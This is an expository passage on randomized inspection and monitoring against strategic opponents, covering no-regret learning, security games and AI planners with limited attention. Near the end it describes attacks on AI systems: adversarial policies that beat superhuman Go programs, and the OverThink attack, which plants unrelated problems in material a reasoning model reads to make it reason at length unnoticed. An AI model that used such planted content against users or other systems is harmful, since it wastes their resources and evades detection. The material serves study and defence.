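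An inspector's opponent has less freedom because it corrupts only one item at a time, but the argument still works. With *k* equally harmful items, a violator who can predict which one will be checked always corrupts a different one and never gets caught. The item corrupted most often accounts for at least 1/*k* of the violations, and an inspector who had always checked that item would have caught them.

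More sophisticated deterministic rules can fail too. Some learning rules add a bonus to options they have rarely tried, so an inspector using one would occasionally check neglected items. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) notes that the best-known such rule, UCB, can do badly against an opponent even though it does well when payoffs follow a fixed distribution. A violator who can calculate the bonus can predict when the inspector will check a neglected item.

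Randomized weighting avoids the problem. In the exponential weights algorithm, the inspector draws an item with probability proportional to its weight:

weight = (1 + ε)^(*U*/*h*)

Here *U* is the total harm that checking the item in every past round would have prevented, *h* is the largest possible harm, and ε is a learning rate. With ε = 1, an item's weight doubles each time its *U* rises by 10. After the eight rounds in the table, *U* is 30 for both A and B and 0 for C, so the weights are 8, 8 and 1. The inspector would check A and B with probability 0.47 each and C with probability 0.06.

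Hartline shows that, with a suitable and usually much smaller learning rate, the average regret over *n* rounds is at most 2*h*√(ln *k*/*n*). For A, B and C, this bound is 0.66 over 1,000 rounds and 0.21 over 10,000. Whatever mix of items the violator used, some fixed check would have kept the average loss to 3.75 or less, so the inspector's expected loss averages at most 4.41 per round over 1,000 rounds. The bound holds even if the violator knows the weights in every round, as long as it doesn't know the draw. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), no algorithm can make regret shrink at a faster rate in general.

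An inspector can also keep the ranking and add noise to it. In Hartline's version, taken from Kalai and Vempala, each item gets a random head start, and the inspector checks the item with the highest total. Against a violator who adapts, the inspector should draw new head starts every round. The guarantee is only slightly weaker, at 0.92 over 1,000 rounds. For an agency that already ranks cases by expected value, this may be the easiest change. But the noise has to be large. Under Hartline's formula, the average head start over 1,000 rounds would be about 210, or 21 times the harm from releasing a bad A.

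### Learning only from what gets checked

These guarantees assume that the inspector eventually learns which item was bad, but many inspectors learn only about the items they check. An item the inspector rarely checks will have few recorded violations, however often the violator corrupts it, so a value-of-information rule based on the raw record may give it a low score.

The standard correction is to divide each result by the probability of the check that produced it. If the inspector checked B with probability 0.25 and prevented a harm of 6, it records 6/0.25 = 24, and 0 for items it did not check. Hartline shows that these records are correct on average. The inspector must also check every item with some minimum probability, since dividing by a very small number would make the records vary widely. A deterministic rule can't use this correction because the items it skips have zero probability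 of being checked.

Learning takes longer with less information. The best bound Hartline reports for this setting is 2.63*h*√(*k* ln *k*/*n*), or about 1.5 for A, B and C over 1,000 rounds. The inspector's average loss would then be at most 5.3, still below the 6 it loses by always checking A. *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* applies the same kind of learning to sensors watching for an intruder and derives regret bounds.

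Low regret protects the inspector in a zero-sum game, where the violator can't push the inspector's average loss above the value of the game by more than the regret. Hartline reports that in games that are not zero-sum, a patient opponent can steer some no-regret learners and gain more than it could by committing to a strategy in advance. Algorithms that meet a stricter condition, low swap regret, prevent this. Low swap regret means the inspector could not have done much better by replacing all its checks of A with checks of B, or by making any other consistent swap. Inspection games with costly checks are usually not zero-sum, so the stricter condition is relevant to them.

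### Randomized sensing

In *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus studied teams of robots that repeatedly patrol an area against an adversary who knows their patrol method. They found that the adversary can often get past a deterministic patrol easily, and in some cases is certain to succeed.

The usual greedy method for choosing sensors repeatedly adds whichever sensor improves detection most. This works well when sensors have diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that a camera adds less when other cameras already cover the area. But the method needs a fixed threat or fixed probabilities over threats. *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments* (Krause, Roper and Golovin, 2011) assumes diminishing returns for each fixed threat but lets an adversary choose the threat. Its algorithm, RSense, efficiently finds a randomized strategy guaranteed to be near-optimal,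 either for managing a network of installed sensors or for coordinating mobile ones such as drones. The paper evaluates RSense on two real-world sensing problems.

The randomized version of such a problem is also often much easier to solve, according to work by Krause and colleagues cited in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017). The paper adds that a decision maker who acts several times can hedge by drawing at random from several actions, any one of which might do badly in the worst case.

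Greedy selection can still be useful if the scores take the opponent into account. *A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram, 2026) separates where to install cameras from which way to point them. The defender fixes the locations but draws the camera directions at random. Ten cameras with four directions each have more than a million combinations, so the algorithm works out each camera's best direction separately while adjusting weights on the intruder's possible paths. The defender chooses locations greedily, scoring each one by how much it improves the value of the resulting game. In simulations, this achieved near-optimal detection.

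### Private information in place of a random draw

A deterministic rule may be unpredictable to the violator because it uses information the violator doesn't have. Suppose the extra cost of checking A rather than B varies from day to day, with every value between −1 and 1 equally likely, and only the inspector knows it. The violator corrupts A with probability 0.391 and B with probability 0.609, and the inspector's beliefs are correct. The scores are then 3.91 and 3.66, so an inspector who subtracts costs will check A whenever its extra cost is below 0.25. The inspector doesn't randomize, but the violator still faces a 0.625 probability that A will be checked.

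John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that almost any mixed equilibrium can arise in this way, as the limit of equilibria in which each player has small private variations in payoff and chooses one action outright. This result is called purification, and Tsebelis's drivers, who each know only their own payoffs, are an example. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* reaches a related conclusion without assuming that the others play an equilibrium. If the players' information meets fairly weak conditions, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure strategy and leave everyone's expected payoff almost unchanged, whatever the others do.

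Purification shows that a rule without a random draw can be safe, but small private variations produce the right frequencies only when the inspector's beliefs are already close to the equilibrium ones. The inspector who began with equal beliefs scores A 1.33 higher than B, so a cost difference of at most 1 never changes the decision, and the violator can safely corrupt B.

The variations must also stay private. If the extra cost depends on the weather, the violator can observe the weather too. If the inspector is a computer program, someone could run a copy of it on the same inputs. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) gives an example in which Bob would cooperate with Alice if he could keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can simulate Bob's exact choices, she can predict the password and take the money, so Bob refuses to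 cooperate and both are worse off. If she can simulate only the probabilities of his choices, a randomly generated password is safe. An inspection program likewise needs a source of randomness that the violator can't copy.

### An inspector with a correct model

Another defence of the value-of-information rule, that the inspector in the example had bad beliefs, overlooks that correct beliefs would have to include the violator's response to each checking rule, as with the supplier who skipped a step. An inspector who could predict those responses would choose 0.625 and 0.375, which amounts to solving the game.

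The inspector also can't count on a deterministic method to learn correct beliefs. Forecasts are calibrated if, for instance, it rains on 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) explains that no deterministic method stays calibrated against every sequence of weather, but a method that draws its forecasts at random can. A deterministic method fails, for example, if it rains whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and stays dry otherwise. The inspector who updated its beliefs had the same problem. Its beliefs about A were right on average, but A was never the bad item in a round when it had the top score.

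Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, found a way around this limit. A deterministic method can be calibrated if the forecaster may give a narrow range instead of a single number, and the end closer to the outcome counts. Its error also shrinks faster than under the usual randomized methods. This would do little for the inspector, because a narrow range around 0.375 would describe the violator accurately, but the inspector would still have to choose between A and B, whose scores would be almost equal.

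The case for always checking A is strongest when there may be no strategic violator. If each item is bad with probability one third, always checking A loses 3 on average, while the mix of 0.625 and 0.375 loses 3.5. Randomizing therefore loses 0.5 more when nobody is trying to avoid the checks, and 2.25 less when someone is. Let *r* be the probability that the inspector faces a violator who knows its rule. Always checking A loses 3 + 3*r*, and the mix loses 3.5 + 0.25*r*, so with these harms the mix is better once *r* exceeds about 0.18.

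### When being seen to look is costly

A single decision maker who can ignore information is never worse off for having it. In a game, having information can leave a player worse off, because the other player may act differently on learning that they will have it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two firms that choose how much to produce. Say production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm sees the other's output before choosing, the other produces 6, knowing that the observer's best reply will be 3. The observer then earns only 9. It would like to threaten to produce 4 whatever it sees, but the threat wouldn't be credible.

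*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) finds a similar effect when a player can buy a chance of seeing the opponent's move. A little information helps the buyer, but when information becomes too cheap, the opponent switches to a safer move and the buyer ends up worse off than if none had been for sale.

In both cases the harm comes from the other player's knowledge. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that the usual comparison is misleading because it compares the equilibria of two different games. When Neyman placed both situations inside one larger game and improved only one player's information, that player could not be worse off in equilibrium. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) restates Neyman's point that a player may prefer not to receive information because others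 would know about it.

Lehrer and Rosenberg also note that extra information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game. In the game with A, B and C, better information about the items therefore can't hurt the inspector, even if the violator knows the inspector has it. But the same result applies to the violator, who can only gain by learning which item the inspector is about to check. If the violator sees the draw before choosing, an inspector using the mix of 0.625 and 0.375 loses an average of 0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 10 = 7.5, the same as the inspector who updated its beliefs predictably. An inspector who can't hide its checks would lose only 6 by checking A every time.

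## Opponents who exploit what an AI planner observes and computes

Unlike the inspector who learned after each round which item was bad, an AI planner with few sensors may never discover that its beliefs are wrong, because it uses those beliefs to choose what to observe. In *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025) say a planner suffers from **inattention blindness** when its beliefs are wrong and it stays unaware of this because it doesn't collect the observations that would contradict them. The term adapts inattentional blindness, which psychologists use for people who miss a large, unexpected change because their attention is elsewhere.

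**Rational inattention** is a theory from economics in which a decision maker ignores information that takes too many resources to obtain or process, or that would not change the decision. A planner that follows the value-of-information rule does the same. This is sensible until an opponent acts in the part of the environment that the planner ignores. Karabag and colleagues give the example of a data thief who leaks files through a slow, primitive channel. The defender doesn't watch that channel because they assume a thief would find it too inefficient.

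### A score for choosing sensors

Karabag and colleagues study a zero-sum game played over many steps between a planner, which is the inspector here, and an opponent, which is the violator. The planner can't see the state of the game directly and can use only some of its sensors at each step. It assumes that the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, and it uses this assumption and the sensor readings to update its belief, the probability it gives to each possible state.

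To choose sensors, the planner computes a score for each set it could use:

score = sum over all states of (remaining uncertainty about the state × stakes in the state)

The stakes are the difference in value between the best and the worst action in that state. The uncertainty is the binary entropy of the state's probability, which is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0 when the planner is sure either way. If the stakes are 10, a state with probability 0.5 adds 10 to the score, one with probability 0.01 adds about 0.8, and one with probability 0 adds nothing. A lower score is better. A driver, for example, needs to know whether the car directly ahead is braking. The speeds of cars in other lanes may be just as uncertain, but they don't affect the decision to slow down, so measuring them wouldn't lower the score.

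Finding the best set of sensors is computationally hard in general, so the planner selects them with the usual greedy method until the budget runs out. It then takes the action with the highest expected value under its updated belief, as though it would see the true state from the next step on.

This works well if the opponent behaves as presumed. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. If the planner keeps the score at or below α at every step, its total expected loss compared with seeing everything is at most

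α/(1 − γ)

The proof shows that the expected loss from choosing the wrong action in a single step is no larger than the score. A loss *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*, so the total expected loss is at most α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1.

The bound holds only if the belief matches the real probabilities. Suppose the planner is certain that the state is "left" when it is "right", and its only sensor gives the same reading in both states. The score is 0 because the planner has no uncertainty to resolve. Yet the planner picks the wrong action at every step.

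### Why deviating is safe for the opponent

The opponent in this model knows the planner's readings and the strategy the planner presumes, so it can work out the planner's belief and how likely the planner is to choose each action. It then picks the reply that is worst for the planner, counting later steps at their equilibrium value.

Karabag and colleagues prove that an opponent who does this at every step gets at least its guaranteed value, the amount it could secure if both sides saw everything. In a zero-sum game, for any mix of actions the planner uses in the true state, the opponent has a reply that holds the planner to the value of the game there or less. The opponent finds such a reply at each step. The equilibrium strategy carries the same guarantee, so the proof shows only that deviating from it is safe. The evidence that deviating gains the opponent more comes from the experiments.

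The opponent also looks only one step ahead. In one of the paper's small examples, the opponent could mislead the planner with its first move and then keep the planner from gaining anything for the rest of the game, but it would have to plan two steps ahead to find this strategy. An opponent that planned further ahead could do more damage than the experiments show.

### The line defence

In the first experiment, a defender moves left and right along one edge of an 11 by 11 grid while an attacker starts from the far side and tries to reach that edge. The game ends when the attacker arrives, and the defender's loss equals the distance between them. Each intended move succeeds 90 percent of the time. At each step, the defender can use one of two sensors, which measure either the attacker's column or how far the attacker has advanced. Each sensor is exactly right 70 percent of the time and off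 by one cell otherwise.

Karabag and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times against each kind of attacker.

| Defender's information | Attacker | Defender's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Full | equilibrium strategy | −0.894 |
| One sensor per step | equilibrium strategy | −0.958 |
| One sensor per step | deviates | −2.876 |

Limited sensing lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.064 when the attacker behaves as presumed. When the attacker deviates, the payoff falls by a further 1.918, about thirty times as much. With the discount taken into account, the attacker arrives roughly three cells away from the defender instead of one.

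An equilibrium attacker moves straight forward and swerves at random near the end, because the defender would have time to follow an earlier sideways move. The defender therefore rarely reads the attacker's column during about the first six steps. The deviating attacker moves sideways during those steps, so between steps 7 and 10 it is often near the side of the grid while the defender still estimates that it is in the middle.

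By step 8 the defender is using the column sensor, and the readings are mostly right, but at first they barely change its belief. Suppose the attacker is in column 8, and the defender gives column 7 a probability of 0.98 and column 8 only 0.02. The sensor reads 8. That reading has a probability of 0.7 if the attacker is in column 8 and 0.15 if it is in column 7, assuming that errors fall equally to either side. By Bayes' rule, the probability of column 8 rises only to

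(0.02 × 0.7)/(0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.15) = 0.09

The defender has treated an accurate reading as a probable error. That calculation would be correct if the defender's starting beliefs were sound. Its belief improves as the column readings accumulate, but by then the defender has too little time left to cross the grid.

### Random sensing with a fixed model

Karabag and colleagues' second experiment used 100 randomly generated games, each with 10 states, 4 actions per player and 10 sensors. The planner chose sensors using the weighted score, chose them to reduce uncertainty without regard to the stakes, chose them at random, or used no sensors. The weighted score gave better results than the other two ways of choosing sensors. But the opponent gained by deviating under every method with limited sensing, including random selection, which suggests that predictable attention is not the whole problem.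 The opponent gained nothing by deviating against a planner with full information.

Random selection keeps the opponent from predicting where the planner will look, but it doesn't change the model of the opponent that the planner uses to interpret what it sees. A fixed model is therefore a separate fault from predictability. The inspector who updated its beliefs about A and B, for example, was predictable even though its model was flexible.

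The experiment doesn't measure how much random sensing could help the planner, because the opponent knows the planner's readings before it moves. Randomizing gives little protection when the opponent can see the result. Some of the opponent's gain may also come from knowing what the planner believes, which would help it even against a planner with a sound model.

### Making an observer's information worthless

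An opponent can also act so that what the observer sees is of little use. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) studies a traveller heading for one of several possible goals. An observer watches the path, infers the goal and places an obstacle where it expects to cause the longest delay. The observer assumes the traveller will take roughly the most efficient route.

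Suppose a traveller has two equally likely goals, each with its own road, and an observer can close one road. Closing the right road adds 6 to the traveller's journey, and closing the wrong one adds nothing. If the traveller heads straight for its goal, the observer closes the right road and adds 6. If the traveller stays midway between the goals for as long as possible, the observer has to guess and adds 3 on average. If the traveller feints toward the wrong goal, the detour adds 1, but the observer closes the wrong road and adds nothing more. Suttle and colleagues give a formula for each kind of deception. The formula for staying midway minimizes the delay the observer expects to cause, and the formula for feinting minimizes the delay the observer's mistaken choice actually causes.

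In this example the observer would have done better without looking, since a blind guess adds 3 on average and a fooled observer adds 0. The result that extra information never hurts a player in a zero-sum game does not apply here, because it concerns equilibrium play and an observer with a fixed model of the traveller is not playing an equilibrium.

On two grid problems, Suttle and colleagues compared their methods with older ones designed for observers who can only watch, and with a cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle. An obstacle did the most harm during steps 1 to 5 in one problem and steps 19 to 30 in the other, when the observer's belief was easy to shift. During those steps, the new methods did as well as the cautious planner or better, and they usually beat the older methods, though one older method overtook them after step 26 in the second problem. At other steps,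 the results were mixed. Two small grids are thin evidence, and Suttle and colleagues call for more experiments.

### Deciding what to think about

A planner that can see the whole board still has to decide which possibilities to work through. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes a computation as a source of internal information, which comes from thinking rather than looking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed rational metareasoning, the theory of how to choose among computations, in the early 1990s. The **value of computation** is the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus a penalty for the computing used. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the planner performs the computation with the highest value, and stops to act when none has a positive value.

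Suppose a planner's favoured move is worth 10, or −30 if the opponent has a strong reply. A safe alternative is worth 8. Checking whether the strong reply exists uses computation worth 0.1. If the planner assigns the reply a probability of 1 percent, the favoured move is worth 9.6 on average. Checking first lets the planner switch to the safe move if the reply exists, which raises the average to 9.98. The gain of 0.38 exceeds the 0.1 used on computation, so the planner should check. At a probability of 0.1 percent, the gain is only 0.038, so the planner should play the favoured move without checking. An opponent who knows the planner's estimates can therefore look for strong replies among those the planner rates as too unlikely to examine.

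Real planners can't calculate the full value of a computation, since it depends on every later computation. A common substitute, described in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), is the myopic value, the expected improvement if the planner stopped computing immediately afterwards. Using it creates another weakness. Suppose that at a probability of 1 percent the planner needs two computations to settle the question, each of which lowers its payoff by 0.1, and that the first alone would never change its move. Together they are worth 0.38 − 0.2 = 0.18, but the first has a myopic value of −0.1, so the planner never starts. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) attributes this difficulty in tree search to the fact that a computation both improves existing estimates and makes further computations possible.

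Programs that play board games mostly use a simpler rule. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program repeatedly walks down a tree of possible continuations and adds one new position at the end of each walk. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the rule by which such programs choose each step of the walk. On its own turns, the program follows the move with the highest total of

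average value + α × *P* × √(*N* − 1)/(1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the probability that a neural network assigns to the move, *N* is the number of positions searched so far from the current one on, *n* is the number of those that come after the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second is a bonus for moves that the program has searched little. With α = 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of 0.01 after the program has searched about 100 positions, and 0.1 only after about 10,000. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, with probabilities from the same network. It therefore spends most of its search on replies that it would consider playing itself.

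*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) cites experiments in which programs performed significantly better when they chose the first step of each walk through the search tree by its value of information. This method uses computation better on average, but it does not protect a program whose estimates have errors that an opponent can find.

### Superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues looked for such errors in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's moves with KataGo's own network, so it modeled its opponent far more accurately than KataGo did.

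The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the team blocked that trick with a hand-written rule, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Its training used 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. The adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. The same adversary loses to human amateurs.

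More search helped KataGo only to a degree. The adversary won 82 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72 percent of 50 games when it searched ten million, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. Like the line defender's, its estimates were confident and wrong until too late, even though KataGo could see every stone. The error was in how it evaluated the position, and the extra search relied on the same evaluation.

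Two other strong programs shared the weakness. The adversary won a few percent of its games against them without further training. An expert player who co-wrote the paper learned the method from game records and, without computer assistance, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The original adversary stopped winning, but a newly trained one won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, at 65,536 positions per move. For the second, the team alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, and the last attacker still won 42 percent of games at the same search depth. For the third, they replaced the type of neural network, in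 case its design caused the blind spot, and an adversary won 78 percent of games. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which human players find easy to handle once they know about it.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources. The defences also increased the resources needed for new attacks. One new adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. The defences therefore gave some protection against opponents with limited resources, but none against an opponent who can keep training. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause of the remaining vulnerability is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself and so practises only against an opponent that reasons exactly as it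 does.

### Making a reasoning model overspend

An opponent may also want only to waste the planner's computation. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually pay for these steps by the token (a word or part of a word), and users often can't see them. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted unrelated problems in material that a model reads while answering a question, such as a web page. They wanted the model to reason at length but still answer correctly, so that nobody would notice.

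Across nine models, the largest increase was 46-fold, when OpenAI's o1 went from about 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440 on simple factual questions. The multiple was so high partly because these questions were easy. The planted problem added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on every set of questions, which on harder puzzles was a six- to tenfold increase. Answers mostly stayed as accurate as before, with exceptions such as Claude 3.7's drop from 80 to 66 percent on a set of murder mysteries. Coding agents used up to about 13 times as many reasoning tokens and still passed all their tests.

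Solving the planted problem doesn't help answer the user's question, so its value of computation is negative. The model misjudges that value because it relies on text that the opponent wrote. Reasoning models can also misjudge it without an opponent. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reviews studies in which models repeated the same reasoning when a question lacked a necessary premise, or agents kept simulating a software environment internally when they could have acted in it. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's principle to agents that operate graphical interfaces, and weighs what each instance of reasoning, tool use or checking adds to the outcome against the time it takes.

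Newer models have not proved more resistant. Kumar and colleagues found that under attack Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, and each token cost much more. Three commercial and open-source filters for malicious input flagged nothing. Having another model strip out irrelevant material eliminated the extra reasoning caused by planted problems woven into the surrounding text, but it halved accuracy because it also removed useful information. Paraphrasing the material reduced the extra reasoning and lowered accuracy less.

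Another proposal is to set the model's reasoning budget from the user's question alone, before the model reads anything an outsider could have altered. This works like commitment in the inspection game. The opponent can still plant a problem in what the model reads, but can't raise the budget.

### Testing the model of the opponent

The line defender needed to read the attacker's column during the first few steps, when its score assigned almost no value to doing so. One remedy is to reserve a share of the observations for testing the planner's assumptions about its opponent, regardless of how those observations score. The planner should make these tests at random times, so that the opponent can't behave as assumed whenever a test is due.

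The planner also has to interpret the test readings differently, or it will dismiss them as errors. It can keep a second model of the opponent, in which the attacker moves freely. Suppose the defender gives this model a probability of 1 percent, and each reading is 0.7/0.15, or about 4.7, times as likely under it as under the presumed model. Five such readings multiply the odds of free movement by about 2,200, from 99 to 1 against to about 22 to 1 in favour. If the defender takes them in the first five or six steps, it still has time to respond. If it starts by giving free movement a probability of zero, no number of readings will change that.

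*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) gives some guidance on where extra sensing is most useful. The defender divides a budget between protecting computers from attack and cleaning up compromised ones, with a sensor on each computer. The paper measures the value of sensing as the percentage by which it lowers the defender's expected cost. In an example with two computers and perfect sensors, sensing was most valuable when one computer's probability of compromise was about 0.1, a kind of threat the paper describes as "weak but plausible". As with the faulty output, information has little value when the defender is almost sure either way, and it is most valuable for threats that the defender would otherwise neglect.

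The peak's exact position is doubtful, because the paper's theorem puts it in the limit as the probability approaches zero, while its calculations put it near 0.1. More importantly, the attacker in this model doesn't respond to the defender. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier work on strategic opponents, in which information was most valuable against stronger ones. A planner can direct sensing at a weak but plausible threat only if it assigns that threat a meaningful probability. The line defender gave an early sideways move almost no probability, so its test readings would have had to come from a reserved share of the budget.

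Testing a system like KataGo means training new attackers against it, which takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest more efficient methods of finding attacks, so that developers can train against many more of them. They also suggest defences that keep updating while an adversary is searching for a weakness.

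### Planning for the worst case

The planner can instead choose the strategy with the best guaranteed result, without assuming how the opponent will behave. The opponent then cannot gain by departing from an assumed behaviour. Wang and colleagues point to methods of this kind that have beaten professional poker players, and to others that work for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a far larger game tree than Go. Both teams consider these methods promising for Go, but neither tested them.

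Worst-case planning is inefficient when the worst doesn't happen. The worst-case planner in Suttle and colleagues' experiments took long routes even if no obstacle ever appeared, and it had no setting for accepting a little more risk in return for a shorter path. The deceptive methods had such a setting, and at its most cautious they produced nearly the same routes as the worst-case planner.

It is also unclear how much better a worst-case planner would have done in the line defence. A defender who sees everything can guarantee −0.894. A defender with one sensor per step can guarantee no more than that, and probably less, but Karabag and colleagues don't calculate how much less. The gap between −0.894 and −2.876 therefore doesn't measure exploitability. Part of it may be unavoidable for any defender with so little information, and an attacker who planned further ahead might have widened it.

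## Randomizing checks over many targets

We could find the right audit probabilities for A, B and C with a few lines of algebra because the inspector had only three items and one check. With 100 items and 10 checks, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of items to check, far too many to list. Police forces and coast guards face problems of this size, and computer scientists have spent much of the past two decades looking for ways to solve them without listing every set.

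### The Stackelberg security game

Economists call games with commitment Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used them to study markets with a leading firm. In a **Stackelberg security game**, the inspector commits to a **coverage**, the audit probability for each target. The violator learns these probabilities, but not which targets will be audited, and then picks a target. Papers on these games usually call the inspector the defender and the violator the attacker.

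*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives each target four payoffs, one to each player for a violation when the target is covered and one to each when it is uncovered. These payoffs don't depend on which other targets are covered, so an algorithm can work with one probability per target instead of one for every possible combination of covered targets. On random games with 20 targets and five patrols, an earlier solver took 4.68 minutes on average, and one that used per-target probabilities took 0.002 seconds.

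The best coverage often leaves the violator indifferent among several targets, so the model needs a rule for ties. The usual rule, called **strong Stackelberg equilibrium**, assumes that the violator picks the tied target that is best for the inspector. This assumption favors the inspector, who can often make it hold by covering that target slightly less, so that the violator strictly prefers it.

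### Raising coverage until the violator is indifferent

If a check always helps the inspector and hurts the violator, a simple method finds the best coverage. Kiekintveld and colleagues call it ORIGAMI, for "Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference". It works as follows:

1. Rank the targets by what the violator would gain from each if nobody checked it.
2. Raise coverage on the top target until it is worth no more to the violator than the next one.
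3. Raise coverage on both, keeping them equally attractive, until they are worth no more than the third. Continue adding targets in this way.
4. When the budget can't bring in another target, divide what is left among the targets already included, so that the violator remains indifferent. Stop early if a target reaches a coverage of 1, because further checks can't make it any less attractive.

Suppose the violator still gains 10, 6 or 3 from corrupting A, B or C undetected, but now loses 5 when caught. The inspector suffers the same harm as before from a missed violation and gains nothing from the penalty. If an item's audit probability is *c* and its undetected gain is *a*, corrupting it is worth

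*a*(1 − *c*) − 5*c* = *a* − (*a* + 5)*c*

| Stage | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | Coverage of C | Checks used | Violator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A level with B | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 6 |
| A and B level with C | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.74 | 3 |
| One check | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 1 | 2.08 |
| No gain left | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.59 | 0 |

With one check, the violator therefore expects to gain about 2.08, and it would take about 1.59 checks on average to make complying just as good as violating. In *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013) derive a formula that gives this gain directly. Once all three items have some coverage, the violator's gain is the sum of *a*/(*a* + 5) over the items, minus the budget, all divided by the sum of 1/(*a* + 5). Here that is (1.587 − 1)/0.283.

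C now gets checked only because of the penalty. Without it, reducing the values of A and B to 3 each takes 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 checks, so an inspector with one check has nothing left for C. With the penalty, each check deters more, so the same reduction takes 0.74 of a check and the inspector can divide the remaining 0.26 among all three items.

The example also shows how much ties can matter. All three items are worth 2.08 to the violator, but the inspector expects to lose 4.72 if the violator picks A, 3.86 if it picks B and only 2.65 if it picks C. Moving one percentage point of coverage from C, half to A and half to B, makes C the violator's best reply. The inspector then loses about 2.68, close to the 2.65 expected under the tie-breaking rule.

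Without commitment, the inspector would use the same coverage but lose more. In the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the violator picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.17, 0.28 and 0.56, and the inspector loses 3.33 on average. As in the game with one item, commitment helps the inspector by changing what the violator does.

Deutsch and colleagues found that a bigger budget can lower the inspector's payoff in the simultaneous game. They compare this to the Braess paradox, in which adding a road to a network can slow traffic. The drop comes at the budget where a new item becomes worth corrupting, which is 0.74 of a check in the example. Just below that budget, the violator randomizes between corrupting A and B, and the checks prevent an average harm of 2.77. Just above it, the violator corrupts C more than half the time, C has almost no coverage, and the checks prevent an average of only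 1.23.

However, Deutsch and colleagues measure the payoff by the harm that checks prevent. In the example, the harm that still gets through falls from 4.73 to 3.77 because C is the least harmful item. An agency that judged itself by what its checks caught would count this improvement as a failure.

### From probabilities to a schedule

An inspector can't check 0.53 of an item, so they have to turn the coverage into a list of actual checks. With one check, this takes one random number between 0 and 1. The inspector checks A if the number is below 0.53, B if it is between 0.53 and 0.88, and C otherwise.

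When an inspector makes several checks, independent draws could select the same item twice. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard method, comb sampling, that avoids this. The inspector lays the items end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its audit probability, then draws one number between 0 and 1 and checks the items at that number, that number plus one, and so on.

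With the coverage that removes the violator's gain, A's interval runs from 0 to 0.67, B's from 0.67 to 1.21 and C's from 1.21 to 1.59. A draw of 0.1 selects A, and adding 1 gives 1.1, which selects B. A draw of 0.4 selects A and, in the same way, C. A draw of 0.8 selects only B, because no interval contains 1.8. The inspector makes two checks 59 percent of the time and one check otherwise, and checks each item with its intended probability.

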